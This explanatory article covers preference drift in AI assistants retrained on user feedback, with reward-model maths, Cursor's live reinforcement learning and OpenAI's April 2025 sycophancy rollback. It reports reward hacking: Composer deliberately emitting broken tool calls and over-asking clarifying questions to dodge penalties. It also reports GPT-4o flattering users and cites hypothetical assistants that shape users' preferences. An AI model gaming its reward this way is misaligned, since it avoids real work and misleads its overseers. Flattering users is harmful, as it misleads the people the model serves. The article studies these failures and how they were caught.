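# Preference drift in deployed AI assistants and the risk of following whoever is most active

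## What is preference drift, and why does it matter for an assistant that learns from its users?

Preference drift is change over time in what the feedback on an AI assistant favours. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, and companies increasingly retrain such models on the conversations and reactions of real users. A thumbs-up, a kept edit or an annoyed reply can each become a training score. The users behind those scores change as people arrive and leave, and some react far more often than others.

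Suppose a company releases an assistant whose first users are programmers. They reward working code and short replies, and the next version is terser. A year later, many of the new users want companionship. They like warmth and questions about their day, and they press thumbs-up much more often than the programmers did. The company trains the same model on both groups' pooled reactions. After a few updates, the assistant asks programmers how they are feeling before it helps with a bug. This change may be appropriate because the assistant now has different users. Or most of its users might still be programmers, who rarely rate replies. The pooled reactions may look the same in both cases.

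### From a reaction to a change in behaviour

Companies build an assistant in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text, after which it can continue a document but is not very good at conversation. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides post-training into imitation of example answers, training on human preferences, and training on problems whose answers a program can check. Drift matters most for the training on preferences, which mainly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to write down as rules.

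The raw material is the preference comparison: one prompt, two replies, and a verdict on which is better. Lambert's example is a user who panics about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one treats the panic as normal and suggests a single practice run before bed. Neither is wrong. A programmer in a hurry might pick the blunt reply and somebody who came for company the warm one, and the comparison records only the choice. (Users of a deployed assistant often rate a single reply with a thumb up or down instead. That calls for somewhat different formulas but raises the same questions.)

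To get from many verdicts to a score, engineers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every reply a hidden number, its reward r, and makes the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B, for a prompt x, depend on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change these probabilities.

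Nobody can observe r, so the company estimates it with a reward model. This is usually a language model with a small added part that gives each prompt and reply a single score. For each comparison, the training loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is close to zero when the chosen reply scores far above the rejected one and grows as the rejected reply scores further above the chosen one. Minimising the loss over the dataset finds the rewards that make the recorded verdicts most probable. The reward model can then score replies that no person has judged.

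Reinforcement learning puts that score to use. The assistant, seen as a policy π, is a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. It generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is only an approximation of what people want, though, and hard optimisation finds the gaps. The result is reward hacking, a higher measured score without the thing the score was meant to measure. (The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made OpenAI's assistant extravagantly flattering, is a well-known case of training gone wrong.) Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage, and maximise

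average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over replies that the new policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two policies are identical and large when the new one often gives replies that the reference would rarely give. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Lambert reports that most implementations still used this penalty in 2026.

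The objective has an exact solution: the best policy gives each reply its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If 60% of verdicts on the panicking presenter favour the warm reply, its reward exceeds the blunt reply's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reference policy gives the two replies equally often, the new policy gives the warm reply 60% of the time with β = 1. With β = 0.1 it does so 98% of the time, and the 40% who liked the blunt reply almost never get it. Repeated retraining can have the same effect even with a strong penalty. If every round uses the previous version as its reference, the changes multiply, and ten rounds at β = 1 with steady 60–40 feedback also result in 98%.

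### One reward function for everybody, at all times

The r in these formulas doesn't depend on who is judging or when. Leaving out the person assumes that everyone shares one scale of better and worse, or that a single scale can stand in for them all. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) identifies this as a common premise of methods that learn from human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that fitting one reward to people who disagree can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for trading one person's wishes against another's that nobody openly chose. The plain version of the fit counts every comparison equally, so someone who leaves fifty comparisons counts fifty times as much as someone who leaves one. A group's effective weight, its share of the training signal, can therefore differ widely from its share of users.

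Leaving out the date means assuming that the scale does not change. Lambert traces this assumption to the origins of reinforcement learning in control problems, where the same action in the same situation earns the same reward, and notes that human preferences drift constantly. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) objects that most pipelines train a single reward model on pooled data, although preferences vary between people and change over time. Training a separate reward model for each user would not by itself account for drift. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes a method for personalised reward models, lists the assumption of static preferences among its limitations.

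*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes et al., 2025) points out that when a reward model has no term for change over time, it treats a real change in preferences as label noise and gives old judgements the same weight as new ones. Suppose an assistant collects 1,000 comparisons a month. For twelve months 80% of them favour blunt replies, and for the next twelve 80% favour warm ones. The pooled data then splits evenly, and the best-fitting difference in reward is zero. Random choices would produce the same fit, even though 80% of comparisons favoured one style in every month. Methods that discount old feedback help the model catch up sooner, but a discount based on age alone doesn't show why the feedback changed.

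Newcomers who merely ask about different things need not make the assistant worse for anyone, because the reward depends on the prompt. A good reward model can score warm replies highly when a user is lonely and terse replies highly when a user pastes an error message. One group's preferences affect the other's replies where their prompts look alike, as with the panicking presenter, or where a habit learned on one kind of prompt spreads to the rest.

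### Four causes of drift

Take a kind of prompt that both groups send. The share of feedback favouring the warm reply is an average of the groups' own shares, each counted by its effective weight. That weight, in turn, depends on the number of users in the group, how many such conversations each of them has, and the fraction of those conversations that leave any feedback. Drift has to come through one of these quantities, and it can have four causes:

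- Population shift is a change in who uses the assistant or how much they use it, as when a wave of people looking for companionship signs up.
- Preference change means that the same people want something different, as when a programmer tires of curt answers and starts to like some encouragement.
- Reporting shift is a change in who leaves feedback, with users and wishes as before, as when a redesign puts a heart button in the chat app but not in the code editor.
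- Induced change is a change in users or their wishes that the assistant's own behaviour causes, as when replies grow chatty and programmers leave.

Induced change works through the same quantities as population shift and preference change, but it begins with the assistant's own behaviour. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. Training the assistant for her future satisfaction favours soothing her worries about health over steadily encouraging her to eat well, and she ends up content with fast food. Her later approval is sincere, but the assistant helped to produce it.

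A small calculation shows how alike the causes can look. Start with 900 programmers and 100 companionship users. Each has ten relevant conversations a month and leaves feedback on one of them. The warm reply wins 20% of the programmers' verdicts and 80% of the companionship users', so it wins 26% overall. Any of the following events lifts that figure to about 50%:

| Cause | What happens | Programmers | Companionship users |
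|---|---|---|---|
| Population shift | 800 more companionship users join | 900 | 900 |
| Preference change | The programmers' share of warm verdicts rises from 20% to 47% | 900 | 100 |
| Reporting shift | Companionship users react to nine conversations in ten | 900 | 100 |
| Induced change | 800 programmers leave because of the assistant's tone | 100 | 100 |

The population shift and the reporting shift even produce the same number of reactions, 1,800 a month. A company could tell them apart by counting accounts as well as reactions. It is harder to know whether the programmers who left did so because of the tone or for another reason, since account counts don't show why people leave.

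Pollsters have faced the same problem. Surveys during the 2012 US presidential campaign appeared to show large swings in support around the first debate. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues argue that campaign events changed who took part in the polls more than they changed how people meant to vote. In the journal version, they call the result "phantom swings".

Statisticians have general terms for part of this. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) splits a change in data into covariate shift (a change in which cases turn up) and concept shift (a change in the outcome for cases with the same recorded features). *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) adds demographic shift, a change in the make-up of the population. How much of a change counts as each type depends on what the data record. If a company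 logs prompts and verdicts but nothing about who is writing, an influx of new users will appear as the same prompt getting a different verdict. This would be classified as concept shift, and it is easy to misread as people changing their minds.

The misreading matters because the causes call for different responses. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates the sources of a model's declining performance to help engineers choose a remedy. If a programmer has come to like encouragement, following her feedback serves her. But *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a considered change of mind from a different answer caused by fatigue or inattention, and only the considered change should alter the assistant. Following a population shift serves the newcomers but makes the assistant somewhat worse for the people who were there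 first, and somebody has to decide how much worse is fair. Following a reporting shift may serve nobody new. In the table's example, 900 programmers want exactly what they wanted last month but get it less often because 100 others have started using the feedback button.

Induced change is the difficult case because the feedback partly reflects what the assistant has already done. More approval after an update may mean that the update was good, that people who disliked it left, or that it lowered the expectations of those who stayed. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single rule can determine which of a person's preferences over time an AI system should satisfy.

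These questions come back with every retraining. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models can keep learning, uses the term continual alignment for the repeated adjustment of an assistant to current preferences and rules. It describes how far new preference data should override old as one of the central problems of continual alignment. A single setting is unlikely to suit all four causes, because an assistant should adjust quickly when users have had a lasting change of mind but not when a button has been redesigned.

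### When drift becomes entrenchment

An assistant can suit its most active users without excluding anyone else. If most users want companionship, and more of them keep arriving for reasons unrelated to the assistant's warmth, then by becoming warmer the assistant is adapting to its users. The programmers, who are outnumbered, may still fairly object to letting the majority decide how it behaves.

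Entrenchment is a narrower problem, in which updates keep favouring one group because earlier updates did, making it ever harder for other people to get what they want. The sign of it is that a group keeps its advantage after the circumstances that produced it have passed. Suppose an advertising campaign brings in companionship users for three months and the assistant becomes warm. The campaign ends, and new arrivals go back to nine programmers for every companionship user. If terse replies return over the next few updates, this was only a lag. But the new programmers may try the assistant, dislike its tone and leave before reacting to anything. The companionship users then still supply most of the feedback, so the next update favours them again even though the campaign is over.

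The cleanest test would run two copies of the assistant, one that went through the campaign and one that did not, and then send both the same stream of new users with the same wishes. If the copies converge, there is no entrenchment. If the campaign's copy remains more tilted towards companionship, the early advantage has become self-sustaining. The test should match the copies on new users rather than current ones, because matching on current users would hide the loss of programmers from one copy, which is the effect being tested. The test also has to outlast the influence of old training data. If a company pools a year of old comparisons, it may need another year of equally strong contrary feedback to outweigh them, even without entrenchment.

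Carroll and colleagues describe reward lock-in, a problem closely related to entrenchment that can occur with a single person. In their example, Bob believes conspiracy theories only while an AI system keeps showing them to him. If the developers learn Bob's preferences during that time and optimise for those from then on, the best policy by that measure is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, even though he would return to his ordinary views if the system stopped. Entrenchment concerns groups, and it can happen without anybody's wishes changing if dissatisfied people leave, or stay but stop clicking.

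## How are assistants trained on live traffic, and what has gone wrong so far?

Entrenchment requires repeated updates, so it matters how often a company retrains its assistant on live traffic, the conversations and reactions of its real users. A speaker at AI Engineer, a conference for developers, described a range of practices. At one end, a team collects a single batch of records from a deployed model and learns what it can from them. In the middle, a team does this at the end of every day. At the other end, one system both serves users and trains the model, which the speaker called the "holy grail" of continual learning. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, has published a detailed account of a system close to this. ChatGPT's updates have come weeks or months apart, and one of them produced the best-known failure.

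### Learning from the Tab key

Cursor started with autocomplete. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, a model called Tab predicts the next change to the code. It may display the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

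Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a competitor, used a separate filter for this. It scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and skipped the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor put the decision into the reward. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

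0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

and showing it pays only when p is above 25%. (The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.)

Training uses a policy gradient method. The model acts with some randomness, and the rewards that its actions earn determine the direction in which to change its weights:

∇J = E[R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)]

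Here J is the average reward, s is the state of the user's code, a is the action, R is its reward and π is the policy. The average E is taken over the current policy's actions. After an update changes the weights, the reactions already collected belong to an earlier policy, and the formula no longer holds exactly. Cursor then has to put the updated model in front of users to collect new reactions. In 2025 a round of deployment and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. According to Jackson and colleagues, most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid labellers, and released a new model every few months.

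The Tab model that Cursor trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed for the same amount of typing. Almost all of the gain came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

When the model doesn't show a suggestion, nobody can accept or reject it, so the model gets no feedback. Suppose Tab is poor at some uncommon programming language, and people who write in it accept only 20% of its suggestions. The reward then favours showing them nothing. Apart from their responses to the few suggestions that randomness lets through, they would stop providing feedback the model could use to improve, while users of popular languages would keep providing it. This would be entrenchment on a small scale. Jackson and colleagues don't break down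 their results by language or type of user, so it is unclear whether anything like this happened.

### A new Composer every five hours

Composer, Cursor's model for larger jobs, reads files, runs commands and edits code when given an instruction. Most of its training uses simulation. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the main reinforcement learning takes place in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions, with extra rewards for coding style and clear communication. The computer that runs Composer's commands is fairly easy to simulate, but the person who reads the result and decides what to ask for next is much harder. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives this difficulty as the reason for training on real users as well.

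Their method, which Cursor described in March 2026, is a cycle:

1. Cursor serves a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, to people who let the editor choose a model for them.
2. Software in the editor records how they respond. One cycle gathers billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these interactions.
3. Cursor turns the responses into rewards.
4. Training adjusts all of the model's weights according to those rewards.
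5. The new version goes through a set of tests, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version and the cycle starts again.

The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. The speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, which means that users were reacting to the same model that is being trained.

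Suppose, for example, that Composer asks a clarifying question in 5% of tasks, mostly when the request is ambiguous, and users respond well. Training makes such questions more common, and by the time they appear in 40% of tasks, many are pointless and irritate users. Data from the older version still shows positive reactions, so further training on it would push the rate higher. Reactions to the current version would reveal the irritation within hours. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data raises the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. They also find that even fresh data is noisy enough to require large batches.

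Training on fresh data also means that the model learns from whoever is using the editor at the time. A few hours of traffic cover the working day in some countries and the night in others. Composer won't necessarily swing between the habits of different continents, because its weights retain earlier learning and a single update may change them only slightly. But without a large pool of old comparisons to slow it down, a loop like Cursor's can respond quickly when the mix of users changes.

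Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the outcomes. The model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the wait for a response, fell by 10.3%. These are useful gains for an automatic process that can run several times a day. But Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or a margin of error, and an average improvement can hide worse results for some users. For example, suppose edits for two groups of users started out persisting at the same rate. If edits now persist 3.5% more often for the group that receives 90% of them, and 8.7% less often for the group that receives the other 10%, the overall increase is still 2.28%. Counting dissatisfied messages also misses people who have given up on the editor, since they don't send any.

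The tests before each deployment offer some protection. They include CursorBench, which the *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes as a collection of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. These tasks are closer to real work than those in many public benchmarks. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used alternatives. Cursor also updates the collection as users' work changes, and has separate tests for problems such as ambiguous requests and interruptions. But engineers at an AI company are an unusual group of programmers, so an update that made Composer worse for beginners might well pass.

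Jackson and colleagues see the influence of particular users as an advantage. Because the method trains on interactions from "specific populations", they write, it naturally supports specialisation, and they were exploring versions of Composer for individual organisations or types of work. Even when nobody has selected the population, a model trained on pooled traffic will specialise in its heaviest users unless the company corrects for their greater weight. The account of Composer's training doesn't mention such a correction.

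It is unclear whether the loop is still running. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had acquired it, and in December SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes a model that the two companies released together in August. Its training summary covers model-generated examples and reinforcement learning on set tasks, but does not mention live reactions.

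### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Composer works through tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file, run a command and so on. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so a broken call could never receive a bad score. If success is worth 1 and failure −1, a task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, and a broken call raises that to zero. Composer learned to produce broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor closed the loophole by counting broken calls as failures.

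The other case was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward was based on the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wanted it to ask some questions, since asking a programmer about an ambiguous request is better than writing the wrong code. But the reward never discouraged asking more, and the share of responses containing edits would have kept falling steeply if engineers hadn't noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward.

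In both cases the model could avoid a penalty by avoiding the work. Tab's reward deliberately allows this because an autocomplete system should often suggest nothing, but it is a loophole when someone has asked the model to do a job.

Reward hacking also happens in simulation. While training Composer 2 in simulation, Cursor's researchers saw the model start to write long chains of reasoning into code comments, or use the terminal for everything, and they added rewards to discourage such habits. Jackson and colleagues think live training increases the risk, because the model can exploit every step from data collection to the reward formula. They also think live training makes hacking easier to catch, because real people with work to do object to it, which turns each attempt into something like a bug report, while a simulated benchmark only records a higher score.

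This argument is reasonable for behaviour that annoys people, as long as the reward reflects their annoyance. With the broken tool calls it didn't, because Cursor was discarding those examples. The argument is weaker for behaviour that people enjoy at the time but that leaves them worse off later.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a slower process than Cursor's. In the year after it launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, the company released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, it tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in one model. The reinforcement learning stage used reward signals for whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's document on how its models should behave), and whether users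 liked them. The relative weights of these signals shaped the result.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory (ChatGPT's ability to draw on a user's earlier conversations). One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI released the new version over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation), which didn't require retraining. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

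OpenAI stated as fact that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, that it had introduced the thumbs reward, and that no test before release specifically tracked sycophancy. It called its explanation of the cause an "early assessment". Each change had looked beneficial individually, but in combination they "may have" contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the thumbs data had likely amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

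OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from earlier that week, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs data as a normal part of how OpenAI taught its models, which suggests that the April change gave data already in use a new or larger role. Neither post reports an experiment in which OpenAI removed the thumbs reward and kept everything else the same. The published evidence therefore doesn't establish the common account that thumbs-up buttons made ChatGPT a flatterer, though that account is plausible.

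Some arithmetic shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of two signals. The primary signal puts an honest reply 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and the thumbs signal puts the flattering reply 2 points ahead. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal, the honest reply leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Now let each of three changes move five percentage points of weight from the primary signal to the thumbs. If the reference policy gives the two replies equally often and the penalty β is 0.1, the best policy behaves as follows:

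| Changes included | Weight on primary signal | Honest reply's lead | Honest reply given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.40 | 98% of the time |
| One | 75% | 0.25 | 92% |
| Two | 70% | 0.10 | 73% |
| Three | 65% | −0.05 | 38% |

A team that tests each change separately sees a fall from 98% to 92% and may consider that tolerable. The numbers are invented, and not all of the real changes shifted weight between two signals, but OpenAI's explanation has this general form.

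OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI went with the measurements over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

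The A/B test was a weaker check than it might appear. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for getting good ratings, so a good result was to be expected whether or not the model had become more useful. The testers judged it by a different standard. User feedback also helped reveal the problem, and to that extent Jackson and colleagues are right that live users expose bad behaviour. But that feedback was among the signals OpenAI monitored over the weekend after the release, when everybody already had the new version.

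OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates. In its earlier post, it had said it planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily in training, let users choose between several personalities, and explore ways of gathering "democratic feedback" on the default. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI acknowledged that one default couldn't suit them all.

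Some of these measures would help less active users more than other measures would. Letting users choose a personality would give people with different tastes different replies, so one group's preferences wouldn't decide the replies everyone gets. Tracking long-term satisfaction should reveal when users tire of flattery, but it would miss those who have already left. The promised optional "alpha" stage, in which interested users try a model before release, would probably attract enthusiasts, whose reactions may already be over-represented.

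OpenAI also admitted that it had not kept up with how people were using ChatGPT. Many now came for deeply personal advice, which the company hadn't seen as much even a year earlier and had not treated as a primary focus. Flattery is more dangerous in that setting than in a request for help with a spreadsheet. OpenAI didn't say whether the new use came from new people or from existing users who had started to confide in the assistant. It also didn't say whether people who wanted advice pressed the thumbs more often than others. The episode is good evidence that a feedback reward can go wrong while use is changing, but it isn't a case of entrenchment. The company restored the old version within days, apparently before any further update could build on reactions to the new one. (GPT-4o itself kept devoted users, some of whom protested when OpenAI eventually withdrew it.)

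### Learning from ordinary conversation

Feedback buttons capture the views of very few users. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give explicit feedback, and notes that those who do often have extreme opinions. Companies can train on other buttons, as Meta did with heart reactions, or on what people type. For example, a user who replies "shorter, please" has judged the last answer and explained what was wrong with it.

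In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University used a language model to classify the messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of user messages, the user tried a request again and included some feedback on the previous answer. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI) comes in two versions. In the first, user-guided rewrites, the model revises an unsatisfactory answer based on the user's follow-up, and training treats the revision as better than the original. The second, user-based rewards, uses requests that got no reaction. A language model summarises the person's earlier conversations as a persona, such as someone who likes statistics and concrete evidence. The assistant then writes 64 candidate answers, and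 a reward model scores them for that persona. The highest and lowest scorers become the preferred and rejected answers.

Both versions then apply direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on pairs of answers without having to fit a reward to them first. It takes the exact formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward, which gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that is the same for every reply to x

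The last term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two rewards. The training loss therefore depends only on how much more likely the new policy makes each reply than the reference policy does. In RLHI the policy receives the persona along with the prompt, so the same request can get different answers for different people.

Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on rewrites. An AI judge that could see the user's history compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's originals. The model won 32.5% of the time before training and 54.9% after, when it was also given a persona as it answered. Ten human participants preferred the trained models to the original Llama in 73–74% of comparisons.

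Jin and colleagues also found that a model trained on conversations from 1,268 people did better than one trained on the same amount of data from just ten. So even a company that cares only about average quality has a reason not to let a few heavy users dominate its data. In another experiment, training on unfiltered feedback raised the score on the user-based test by only 2.5 points, compared with more than 23 when a reward model weeded out poor examples. But the noise they describe includes signals "misaligned with common expectations", along with harmful or self-contradictory feedback. Some of those signals may come from people with unusual tastes, so filtering could also remove minority preferences. The researchers also kept only users with enough conversation history and meaningful feedback, which leaves out the most occasional users.

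DRIFT (Dissatisfaction-Refined Iterative Preference Training, unrelated to preference drift) focuses on complaints. In the WildChat data that Wang and colleagues used, about 12% of conversations contained dissatisfaction and 5% contained satisfaction. Their method uses the answer a user disliked as the rejected answer, and the current model writes the preferred answer given the complaint. After a round of DPO, the improved model writes new preferred answers for the next round.

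On WildBench, a test of difficult real requests, two rounds of DRIFT training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 48.7 to 51.7 and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 55.1 to 58.3. A rival method, SPIN, which reuses a fixed set of answers that satisfied users, lowered the smaller model's score to 37.9. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to DRIFT's fresh preferred answers, because a model that has already learned from a fixed set has little left to learn from it. When DRIFT training ran for five rounds, the smaller model's score peaked in the fourth and fell slightly in the fifth.

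However, users never see the answers that DRIFT treats as preferred. The method assumes that the new reply is better than the one a user complained about, which will usually be true, but no user has confirmed it. It also learns only from users who complain, so it learns nothing from those who get a bad answer and close the window.

In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, published by Microsoft in 2026, Ye, Dong and colleagues have a model extract general lessons from records of its deployment. A procedure called context distillation then trains the model to behave without the lessons in its context as it would with them, and the improved model goes back into deployment to collect more experience. The lessons worked much better than the raw records. Ye and colleagues also found it critical that the lessons come from the same model that learns from them, which agrees with Cursor's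 experience of on-policy data. But they tested the method in text-based games, where players agree on what counts as winning.

None of these three projects involved a live assistant. RLHI and DRIFT used stored conversations between people and ChatGPT, not the model in training, so nobody could react to the updates or leave because of them. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from running their method in a continuous loop with real users. Their experiments show that a model can learn plenty from conversations, but they can't show how users would respond to changes in the assistant.

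### What OpenAI discloses about its current practice

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show how often ChatGPT changed in the first eight months of 2026, but not how much of the change came from training on live feedback. The company updated its Instant models, which handle everyday conversation, on 10 February, 3 March, 16 March and 28 May. Most of these updates concerned tone and style. OpenAI wrote that the 3 March version "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. This could equally mean that the company trained the model on users' reactions or that staff read complaints and adjusted the training themselves.

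Other entries show that user preferences can change ChatGPT without retraining. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced the default time one of its reasoning models spent thinking before answering, after observing that users preferred faster responses. It accidentally reduced the Extended setting too, which is for people who would rather wait for a more thorough answer, and corrected the mistake in early February. OpenAI didn't specify in the notes which users preferred speed or how strongly. Users who want more thorough answers can still get them if they know about the Extended setting, but a change to the model's weights would affect everyone.

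In June 2025, OpenAI also rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after release, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. The update was meant to improve the length of replies.

The notes don't specify how often OpenAI trains on live reactions, what share of the reward those reactions supply, or whether it limits how much one person can contribute. Cursor has been far more open about its training cycle, but it hasn't disclosed the last two either. Without that information, outsiders can't work out how much weight any group of users has in either company's training.

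## How have the users of AI assistants changed?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish statistics on who uses their assistants and what for. Both companies use a language model to sort conversations into categories, and researchers see only the totals. The longest record covers ChatGPT.

### From early adopters to the general public

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults were using it. OpenAI doesn't collect users' gender, so the researchers inferred it from first names. In early 2023, roughly 80% of weekly users had typically masculine names, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). Among users whose names the researchers could classify, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people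 are using ChatGPT*.

According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, which excluded minors, users aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages. If people of all ages reacted to replies equally often, this group would supply nearly half of the training signal.

Chatterji and colleagues had a model judge whether each message in a sample of ChatGPT messages was probably part of somebody's work. A request to rewrite an HR complaint counted as work, but a question about whether ice reduces pimples did not. They found that non-work messages rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages increased 3.4-fold over that year, while other messages increased eightfold. Because pooled feedback is an average, people who use ChatGPT for work could lose influence over it even as they use it more.

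Programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%, though both uses feature heavily in public debate about chatbots.

OpenAI now publishes similar figures regularly in a dataset called Signals. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the October release, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on the plans that individuals use. The sample is a million messages a month from adults. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 files and reported these changes, among others:

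| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| From users with typically feminine names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| From users aged 18–24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |

The balance of names seems to have moved little since mid-2025, although the earlier figure counts users and the later one counts messages. The age mix is still changing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 gained share in almost every country in the year to mid-2026, and by more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia. ChatGPT's users have also become less likely to write in English. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active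 users now mainly write in another language, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, and that the number of users has grown fastest in Africa and Asia.

Data from Signals and the earlier study can't reliably be combined into one trend. Rijo (2026) points out in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that OpenAI enlarged the sample for the October release and restated past months. In the restated series, non-work messages rise from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026, which is below the 73% that Chatterji and colleagues found for June 2025. Combining the two would show a shift back toward work use that probably never happened. OpenAI also adds random noise to protect privacy, so small movements mean little, especially in small groups.

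Signals leaves out people who have deleted their accounts or refused to let OpenAI train on their conversations. This is a weakness for most purposes but an advantage for studying training, because the sample comes from people whose messages OpenAI may learn from.

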